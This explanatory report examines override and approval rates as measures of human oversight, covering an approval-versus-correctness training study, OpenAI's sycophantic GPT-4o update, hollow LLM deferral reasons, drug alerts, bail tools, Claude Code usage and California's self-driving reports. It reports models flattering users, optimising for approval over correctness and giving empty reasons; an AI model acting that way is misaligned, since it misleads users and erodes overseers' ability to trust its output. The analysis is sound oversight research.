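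The paper also reports results from rewarding the models only for being right, which for a program meant passing every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question task, the team had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure". Approval therefore failed to track correctness here too, having earlier risen without any improvement in the models. The experiment used models from 2024, and the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

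In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and the company believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

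Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had built an evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the figures were positive. It finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

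The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of measure as the training, a problem that many offices share. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the figures it examines in such trials, and it had just added ratings of this kind to the training. A model that had learned to please users would do well in a test of whether users were pleased. Only the expert testers used a different standard, but there were few of them and they could not quantify their concern.

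This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it contains no figures. The case does not prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more definitely that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

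The same could happen in the benefits office if the supplier retrained its model on the recommendations caseworkers had accepted. If caseworkers tended to accept refusals that cited a regulation, whether or not it applied, the model would learn to cite regulations. The approval rate would rise, and the supplier could present this as evidence that the retraining had worked.

### Written reasons with nothing in them

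Many organisations ask for written reasons because a reason seems harder to fake than a click. Bentley found that people distorted their decisions less when they had to explain them, which gives this view some support. But a language model can produce a fluent paragraph about any case with very little computation.

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, looked at whether such paragraphs contain anything useful. Both work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. They invented 300 banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts, and gave them to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model. It could approve a case, approve it with conditions, decline it, escalate it or defer it, and had to give reasons. A deferral is only helpful if the person who picks up the case can see what is missing and what would settle the matter.

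In one version of the experiment, the model had only a written policy. In the other, fixed rules outside the model decided the clear-cut cases. For example, the software deferred most cases with a completeness score below 0.15 and filled in a template with the score, the threshold and what would resolve the problem. Other checks rejected very short or repetitive reasons and required the model to choose among three candidate decisions.

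With only the written policy, 27.3% of the deferrals contained too little information to be useful. With the fixed rules, 7.4% did. This improvement came from taking decisions away from the model, as de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González acknowledge, and not from better reasoning by the model. The researchers automatically gave full marks to every deferral written by a rule. Among the deferrals that the model itself wrote under the fixed rules, about 41% still contained too little information. For the overall figure to be 7.4%, the rules must have written roughly four in five of the deferrals.

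The comparison is also statistically weak. The model deferred so few cases under the written policy that the difference between 27.3% and 7.4% could be chance (p = 0.162). The reported uncertainty is consistent with about ten deferrals, perhaps three of them empty. The evidence is stronger for a second set of cases, from which the researchers had removed some information. In that set, 45.3% of deferrals were empty under the written policy and 8.8% under the fixed rules. The difference is statistically significant, though the automatic full marks affect this comparison too.

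Those cases with missing information also show that better reasons can accompany worse decisions. With the fixed rules, the average score for the information in a deferral rose from 0.77 to 0.85 out of 1, while the share of right decisions fell from 90.9% to 38.8%. An auditor who read only the reasons would have preferred the set with far more errors. The fall in accuracy is somewhat unfair to the system, though, because the researchers set the right answers before removing the information. Deferring an incomplete case could therefore count as a mistake even when it was sensible.

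In another test, the researchers presented each case again with the same numbers but reordered the fields and described the risks in softer language. The decision changed in 33% of cases under the written policy and 26% under the fixed rules. If a change of wording could have reversed a decision, a written reason that cites the risk score is poor evidence that the score determined it.

The score for empty reasons is itself a proxy, which software calculated from a checklist that awards points for certain words, for numbers and for length. A deferral counts as empty if it scores below 0.3 for specificity or for explanation. One of the paper's examples is a request for "further review due to the complexity of the situation" that mentions unnamed risk factors. It scores 0.45 for explanation but only 0.25 for specificity, so it counts as empty. The checklist gives 0.10 for the word "specifically",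 so adding that word would raise the specificity score to 0.35. The deferral would then no longer count as empty, even though it would give the reader no new information.

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González present their result as a case of Goodhart's law, and even name the regressional variant. But they did not train the model or reward it for its reasons, so they could not observe a good signal getting worse. They found that many of the reasons had the form of an explanation without the content, which makes them a poor proxy from the start. To test for decay, someone would have to train a model on the checklist score while people who knew the cases judged whether its deferrals were becoming more useful.

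## Override and approval rates in deployed systems

Hospitals, courts and software companies have published override and approval rates from ordinary work, where the consequences are real but nobody has planted known errors to test the reviewers. The rates range from a few per cent to over 90%, partly because people counted different things. Only some of the studies checked whether the overrides were right.

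### Doctors and drug warnings

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug could interact with another. The doctor overrides the warning by going ahead with the order. These systems have mostly used fixed rules rather than trained AI models, but researchers have studied doctors' responses to them since about 2000.

Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual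 information* traces a wider cited range, 49% to 96%, to a 2006 review. Chance explains almost none of the variation between the 16 studies in the 2024 paper, so override rates really do differ between hospitals, and any one hospital's rate may be far from 90%.

These override rates are much higher than the small share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject, but the two rates have different denominators. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, counted 39,286 warnings for 374,133 drug orders in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. If the doctors had overridden every warning, their override rate would have been 100%, but they would have gone against the software's warnings on only 10.5% of all orders.

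Park's team also checked whether the warnings and the responses were right. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records for 382 warnings and sorted them as follows:

| | Doctor kept the order | Doctor changed the order | Could not be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning suited the patient | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Warning did not suit the patient | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Only 28 of the 382 warnings (7.3%) were appropriate. Doctors overrode 96% of the inappropriate warnings, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate ones. The panel judged 353 of the 382 responses (92.4%) to be appropriate. This high score mostly reflects how few warnings were appropriate, since a doctor who overrode every warning without reading it would have responded correctly 354 times.

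The study also found that the log undercounted overrides. Doctors often cancelled an order after a warning and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. The log recorded these cases as compliance, but Park's team counted them as overrides. The team checked the records for 200 warnings logged as overridden and 182 logged as heeded, and found 355 overrides in all. At least 155 of the 182 "heeded" warnings had therefore been overridden.

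An earlier study by the same team, which relied on the log alone, had reported an override rate of 61.9%, against 92.9% here. The new definition explains part of the difference, but the team had also chosen 20 warnings that doctors override especially often, and the hospital had changed its database of rules in the meantime. Because of how the warnings were chosen, the 7.3% does not describe all of the hospital's warnings. Agreement between the reviewers was only moderate on whether a warning was appropriate and only fair on whether the response was.

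Other expert reviews reached very different conclusions about whether overrides were appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Experts considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors compared the reason for each override with published guidelines and the patient's chart.

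In two of the studies, both covering January 2009 to December 2011, doctors overrode about 60% of warnings about drug interactions. Experts found 68% of those overrides appropriate in one study and 12% in the other. The gap may come from different criteria or different samples. It does not come from careless marking, because the experts within each study agreed closely with each other. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the study with the higher figure, took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Because most of these overrides were appropriate, a manager who used the override rate to find careless doctors would have accused many of them unfairly.

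A single bad rule can also account for a large share of overrides. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings that one teaching hospital's software classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, but almost half of the warnings were for one combination of two types of blood thinner. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. This suggests most of the overrides were harmless, although a pharmacist not recommending a change is weaker evidence than a panel judging the override appropriate.

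Overrides can still be unsafe. Five of Poly's 23 studies looked at patient harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues likewise found that only five of 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. Doctors who see many bad warnings can learn to dismiss the few good ones, which would explain why doctors in Seoul dismissed 15 good warnings. If a hospital responded by setting a lower target for overrides, it would pressure doctors when the main fault lay in the rules.

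### Judges who depart from a risk score

Bail records allow a stronger test, because a court eventually learns what happened to the people it released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A scoring tool recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

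The researchers counted people as detained if a judge set bail and they did not pay it. Some of the recorded overrides may therefore reflect whether the defendant could afford bail as much as the judge's opinion of the risk. The researchers defend this classification by arguing that setting a high bail usually amounts to a decision to detain.

To evaluate the overrides, the study compared each judge's results with those the tool would have produced while releasing the same share of people. The shares have to match because a lenient judge and a strict one could agree completely about who is risky and still override the tool in different cases. A judge who releases 83% of defendants, for example, is compared with a rule that releases the 83% with the lowest risk scores. If fewer of the people the judge released go on to miss a court date or face a new arrest than would have under the rule,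 the judge's overrides have improved on the tool's decisions.

The difficulty is the selective labels problem, since some of the people the tool would have released were in jail. Angelova and colleagues got round it in three steps:

1. They used the fact that the court assigned judges to shifts in a way that gave them similar defendants, once the analysis allowed for the time of the shift.
2. For all defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. A judge who releases almost everyone reveals the misconduct rate of almost the whole group. They drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.
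3. They repeated this for a range of risk scores, which gave an estimate of the tool's performance at each judge's release rate.

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and about 69% did worse than a rule that released people at random, though the 69% figure has a margin of error of roughly 28 points either way. The data were too noisy to rate individual judges reliably.

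The judges appear to have chosen poorly whom to hold, because misconduct among the people they released was 15.9%, while the estimate for releasing everyone was 14.7%. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, about 15 per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free to commit them.

The method assumes that the straight line is a fair guide to what happens at 100% and that judges should consider only misconduct, which is all the law in this city allows them to consider. The result held up in several checks. The estimated share of underperforming judges was at least 87% in a version that extrapolated less and 91% in a version that gave serious crimes more weight. However, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because police may arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones.

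An override log would have been little help in finding the 10% of judges who beat the tool. Better and worse judges overrode it at similar rates, for people with similar scores and records. They seem to have differed in how they used information outside the score. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also relied too heavily on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. A judge's performance in the first half of the cases was a fair predictor of performance in the second half.

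These results, compared with Dane County's, strongly suggest that override rates are a poor guide to decision quality. Judges there overrode 48% of the harsher recommendations and 11% of the more lenient ones, close to the 54% and 12% here. Yet in Dane County the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges on missed court dates and violent offences. The tools and the definitions of error differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a supervisor who had only these percentages would have no reason to suspect that the judges' overrides helped in Dane County but hurt here.

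A single override rate can also hide unequal treatment of different groups. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of the evidence on such policies, reports that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites a study in which judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. A court's overall override rate could remain stable while this gap widened.

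### When disagreement carries a risk for the judge

The bail records also provide a rough test of how electoral pressure affects judges' use of the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow the tool's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards they returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

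A court that used agreement with the tool as its governance metric would have recorded an improvement before each election, probably because judges have more to fear from voters when they release a high-risk defendant against the tool's advice than when they detain someone unnecessarily. Nobody had set a target for agreement, so this isn't a textbook case of Goodhart's law, but it is good field evidence that pressure can change an override rate without a clear change in results.

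Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright considers the results consistent with the idea that a recommendation lets judges share the blame for a mistake. If so, reviewers agree partly to protect themselves, and a high approval rate could mean that they value this protection more than the advice.

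### Welfare and child protection

Researchers sometimes use the override rate to decide whether human oversight is real. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six systems in American states and counties and grades the human role in each from 0 to 2. It gives a 0 when oversight is absent or nominal, which it judges by how often reviewers are known to have rejected the system's recommendations.

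The test is practical because agencies may have such figures when they have nothing better. But it would give a poor grade to careful staff who use an accurate model. In the Polish job centres described earlier, where some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, the test would have correctly flagged weak oversight. It would not have shown that the managers were the cause, and retraining the advisers would have achieved little.

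Officials do not always follow an algorithm's recommendations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites an evaluation of a child protection screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. There was no incentive to exaggerate this success, since the paper argues that people are generally bad at deciding when to override an algorithm.

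An office-wide average can also mislead because opposite biases among reviewers can cancel out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Both lower decision quality, but they move the override rate in opposite directions. Suppose a benefits office uses a model with an error rate of 10%. Half of its caseworkers approve everything, and the other half, who distrust the model, override 20% of its outputs more or less at random. The office's override rate is 10%, the same rate that perfect reviewers would produce.

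### Coding agents

Approval and interruption rates for the same users can suggest opposite conclusions about whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which users interrupted the program rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the program finishes, asks something or is stopped.

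Someone who judged oversight by approvals would conclude that experienced users had become lax, while someone who counted interruptions would conclude the reverse. Anthropic's explanation is that people change their method. Beginners check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the program work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the company also mentions other possibilities:

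- Manual approval is the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting once they know it exists.
- Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which naturally need more human input.

Part of the change may also reflect a different mix of users rather than growing experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from occasional ones from the start.

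An interruption also doesn't reliably show that a user caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the program was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified the interruptions, and nobody judged whether they were right or counted the harmful actions that users failed to stop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that, in the same data, experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rise from 5% to 9% of turns is nearly a doubling but still leaves 91% uninterrupted, so the data fit both readings.

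Anthropic's internal data included some information about results. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A better model is a reasonable explanation for the drop in interventions. But Claude classified which tasks had succeeded, and a company's own engineers are not typical users.

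The study's broader figures for human involvement are biased upward. Among requests from agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude's classifications of "no human involved" were nearly always right, but it sometimes misclassified requests without human involvement as having it, so the company treats the estimate as an upper limit. Involvement also appeared to be less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), so an overall average would overstate it for the tasks that need more supervision.

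### Hiring by traffic light

In recruitment, a recorded human decision can involve almost no human judgement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on automated hiring in Britain, describes employers whose software scores each applicant's suitability. Most of these employers thought the software supported a human decision, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO concluded that in practice the employers were often making fully automated decisions.

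In the ICO's case study, the software marks applicants green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green applicants, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The log records a human rejection for every red applicant, but the ICO treats these rejections as automated because the manager only applied the software's rating.

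An employer that looks only at its overall override rate could easily miss that a manager is rejecting red-rated applicants without careful review. Suppose a screening system rates 150 of 1,000 applicants green (accept), 250 amber (no recommendation) and 600 red (reject). The manager reads the green applications carefully and turns down 60, then rejects all 600 red applicants at a glance. The manager has overridden 60 of 750 recommendations, or 8%, which looks like healthy independence. But the rate is 40% for green and zero for red, which should at least prompt someone to read a few red applications.

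The ICO does not give override rates, and it did not test whether the rejected applicants were suitable. Its finding is only about whether people exercised judgement, not how good that judgement was. The score might have been right about nearly all the red applicants, but the employers would never find out, as with refused loans.

Self-reports suggest more oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. These figures don't directly contradict the hiring report, because the organisations were not all recruiters, but the employers in that report had also believed that people were in control.

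The same confusion affects official statistics. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024. The ICO attributes this partly to organisations describing their systems as "decision support", and infers that many of those systems keep a human involved. Its own findings on recruitment are a reason to doubt that inference, at least for hiring.

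Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires. No such relationship was evident among the bail judges, so an employer would have needed data on how the hires performed to know that a high override rate was a bad sign.

### A good model, an inattentive reviewer or a penalised one

Suppose a benefits office reports an override rate of 1%. Three quite different offices could produce that figure from 1,000 recommendations, even if none of their caseworkers ever overrode a correct one:

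| | Wrong AI outputs | Errors the caseworkers notice | Overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, careful caseworkers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Weaker model, inattentive caseworkers | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Weaker model, caseworkers penalised for disagreeing | 100 | 70 | 10 | 90 |

If a manager demands an explanation for every override, caseworkers might override only the 10 worst of the 70 mistakes they notice. The logs would then show 10 overrides and no record that caseworkers had noticed the other 60 mistakes.

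Review times might reveal inattentive caseworkers if they approve claims faster than anyone could read them. But careful caseworkers with an accurate model and frightened ones with a weak model could both spend several minutes on each claim before approving it. If an independent estimate of the model's error rate showed that the model was weak, inattention and fear would remain as possible explanations. Telling these apart requires evidence of what caseworkers believed when they approved the claims, such as confidential interviews or private notes of their own answers.

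A change in the penalty can also help explain why staff rarely override the model. If the manager stopped demanding explanations and overrides rose from 10 to 60 while the model, the claims and the staff stayed the same, fear would be the natural explanation for the earlier low number. The elections gave researchers such a change for judges, but most of the other records here don't include one.

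## A case history: California's self-driving disengagement reports

For more than a decade, California collected something close to an override count from every company that tested self-driving cars on its public roads. The press turned the count into a ranking, and companies at both ends came to reject the count. The state abolished it in April 2026. Unlike most of the court and hospital records, this count came with open pressure to score well.

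California legalised self-driving car testing in 2012, according to the State Assembly's briefing paper for a hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In 2014, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for test cars with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take control. Companies had to report their test miles and disengagements each year. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement happened when the technology failed, or when safe operation required the driver to take over at once. Companies judged for themselves whether the second condition was met.

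Like any override count, this one combined necessary interventions with needless ones and left out those the driver should have made but didn't.

### From report to ranking

Journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and compared the results. The Robot Report called Waymo and Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse" for 2020. The California DMV never endorsed this use. Its press release about the last full year of reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), repeated that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

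The 2019 figures come from VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* and Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020):

| Company | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 0.076 |
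| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 8.5 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 |

Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had a lower rate than Waymo, but with only six disengagements, its true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.12. Its rate had been 4.86 the year before, and nobody could tell from the totals whether the software, the roads or the reporting had changed. Tesla drove 12.2 miles without a disengagement, which gave it a rate of zero, the best possible.

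The top of the 2020 ranking also depended on small counts. Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise 28,520, based on about 21 disengagements for Waymo and 27 for Cruise. Two more disengagements for Waymo would have reversed the order.

### The companies' objections

In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson (2020), complained that people treated the data as a "report card". He had an obvious interest in saying so, since Aurora's rate was about 140 times Waymo's, but his argument is sound. In *Defining progress in 2020*, Aurora asks whether 100 million miles on flat, empty roads are comparable with 100 miles in a busy city such as Pittsburgh. Aurora also told VentureBeat that in a typical mile in 2019 its cars met about three times as many vehicles as in 2018 and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. Its disengagement rate fell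 only from 11.5 to 10.6, but its cars could still have improved a lot, because they were driving on harder roads.

Objections from the leading companies are harder to dismiss as excuses. Cruise's technology chief, Kyle Vogt, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134%. Waymo said in February 2020 that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities.

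Waymo had previously advertised its disengagement rate. Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) presented a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles as a sign of progress, and Waymo (2019) publicised a further fall to 0.09. The company rejected the metric in the year Cruise almost caught up, which is a reason for some scepticism about its motives. The transport lawyer Jim McPherson told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because companies were not explaining each disengagement properly.

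### How the number could improve without safer driving

The simplest way for a company to lower its disengagement rate is to test on easier roads. Suppose a car needs 0.5 takeovers per 1,000 miles in the city and 0.05 on the freeway. If the company splits its testing equally, its rate is 0.275. If it moves to 90% freeway driving, the rate falls to 0.095 with no change to the car. In Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, the self-driving car expert Bryant Walker Smith said that to look better "I'd do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do the real testing elsewhere. Smith was describing what a company could do, but Vogt believed that the metric was already pushing companies towards easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. His claim is an accusation by a competitor whose own company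 tested in San Francisco, and testing it would require each company's mileage by type of road over several years.

A company could also report fewer of its takeovers. There is reasonable evidence that companies read the definition differently. The Brad Ideas blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* says, "Different teams report different things." Vogt said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to others or out of caution, and companies had to decide whether safety had required those takeovers.

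According to a Waymo report quoted by Consumer Watchdog, the company replayed takeovers in a simulator to predict what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. This is a sensible way to find dangerous faults. But if a company reported only the takeovers that its own simulations showed were necessary, a simulator that underestimated danger would improve the company's record. Waymo's description does not show that it left out any takeovers for this reason, and none of these accounts documents a company narrowing its reading of the reporting rule to look better.

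Safety drivers might also wait longer before taking over. Urmson told Claims Journal that judging companies by their disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers will feel pressure when deciding whether to take over. Hesitation would make the rate misleading, and it would also be dangerous, since safety drivers are there to prevent crashes. Urmson gave no example of a driver hesitating for this reason.

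Cruise's 2019 record comes closest to evidence that testing practice affected the disengagement rate. Cruise reported 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of the year and 25 in 502,755 miles in the second. The rate fell from 0.13 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles, which is too large a drop to be chance. VentureBeat reports that Cruise attributed the drop to upgrades combined with "revamped testing procedures". The new procedures might have stopped needless takeovers, changed the routes or made drivers slower to act, but no figures separate these effects from those of the upgrades.

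Finally, companies could do their difficult testing in another state. Claims Journal reports that Arizona and Florida became hubs for testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements, but this doesn't show that companies went there to improve their Californian rate. They may have just wanted to keep their results private, and other differences in regulation could also have attracted them. Aurora moved much of its testing into simulation, which also fell outside the count, but it had an engineering reason to do so because it could run more than 750,000 virtual tests a day.

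So companies had an incentive to game the disengagement rate, but there is little public evidence that any did. The case is stronger evidence that the rate was a poor proxy for safety from the start than that pressure made a good proxy unreliable.

### The case for the reports

For years the public had little other data on self-driving cars. In 2020, Claims Journal called the reports the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* used the 2016 reports to show how much each of nine companies was testing, where, and what went wrong. Readers could not have learned from the companies' advertising that Waymo accounted for over 95% of the miles that year.

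The written explanations were probably more useful than the totals, because they could identify faults that an engineer or a regulator can act on. The Drive's *California reports highlight autonomous cars shortcomings* describes how the DMV asked eight companies to clarify their 2017 reports. Waymo had the lowest rate, with 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles, but it disclosed in its clarification that one of its cars had failed to detect a sign forbidding a right turn on red.

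Very large differences in the rate may also have carried some information. Differences in roads and definitions could easily explain the gap between Waymo and Cruise, but they would have to be extreme to explain all of the gap between either company and Aurora.

### The cars that did not have to report

Companies had to report disengagements only for cars they were testing, not for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. The count therefore excluded the cars that mattered most to the public. According to the California State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. All companies together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

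Nearly half of those test miles were driverless. Deactivating the system still counted as a disengagement if safety required it, but no driver was on board whose takeovers could reveal a problem.

The gap mattered in 2023, when Cruise's commercial cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections. The DMV had no routine count of such stops and learned of them through social media and news reports. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have extended disengagement and collision reports to deployed cars from July 2025, but in February 2026 the DMV still described them as exempt from disengagement reporting.

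### What replaced the count

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive in the nation. They end disengagement reports and introduce several narrower ones. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who must file each:

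| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles travelled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| System failures | Yes | No | Only cars that need a person ready to take over |
| Immobilisations | No | Yes | Only cars that need no such person |

Crash reporting began immediately. Monthly reports started on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports from deployed fleets were due by 30 September.

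The California DMV's stated reason for the change was that disengagements had little to do with safety, not that companies had gamed them. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV accepts the industry's argument that disengagements had "the least direct nexus with safety" of the measures under discussion, because drivers often take over for routine reasons. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) shows that commenters had asked for system failures to replace disengagements, partly to reduce the burden of reporting.

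In the final statement, the regulator also says that the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The rule actually covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, so part of the regulator's criticism was of a requirement that the rule did not contain. Some companies may still have reported more than they had to.

### Which of the new measures could be gamed

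The new counts affect companies more directly than the old ranking did. The California DMV's *Order to adopt Article 3.7 regulations* requires a company applying to test without a driver to submit its system failures, crashes and hard-braking events from the previous year. Its permission to test therefore depends partly on figures it produces about itself. It is too early to know whether any company will manipulate these figures, but the definitions show where one could.

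Hard braking has the most exact definition. Companies must report when a test car's braking cuts its speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A company would have no hard braking to report for a car that never decelerated faster than 4.9 metres per second squared.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops after about 16 metres and triggers a braking report. If it brakes at 4.9, it needs 23 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 mph. This triggers no braking report, though the crash must be reported. If the obstacle is 25 metres away, the car stops in time at either rate, but the gentler braking leaves a smaller safety margin and a cleaner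 braking record. The car could also avoid a braking report by braking at 7 for 0.4 seconds and then easing off to 4.9.

A low count can also reflect better driving, because a car that notices hazards earlier can brake more gently. The DMV was concerned that a high count could mislead the public too, so it narrowed the definition to spare companies from reporting "benign safety maneuvers." There was still good reason to collect the data. According to the Assembly's paper, rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and federal investigators had examined Cruise for braking too hard. But the count omits hard stops on 25 mph streets, and companies don't have to report braking by deployed cars at all.

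System failures seem the easiest to under-report. A company testing with a driver must report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. If a driver brakes because the car seems slow to notice a cyclist, the company can call this a failure or a precaution. Companies had much the same discretion under the old rule. The DMV can request camera footage and sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a reported failure, which makes a false description risky. But it is less likely to request data on a takeover that the company never reports as a failure.

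An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A company could reduce the count by relying on remote assistants, who advise the car without driving it, but it's unclear whether this would work because the reporting form includes an option for cars that move on an assistant's command. A long stop isn't necessarily reportable. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not have counted under the new definition. But police and residents can see when a car is blocking a street, and they can contradict a company's figures.

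Mileage is hard to falsify, but companies can easily choose where they drive. Extra miles on quiet roads would lower every per-mile rate, as they did with disengagements. The permit rules limit this by requiring companies to test throughout the area and conditions in which they intend to operate, and to complete at least 50,000 miles for an ordinary car.

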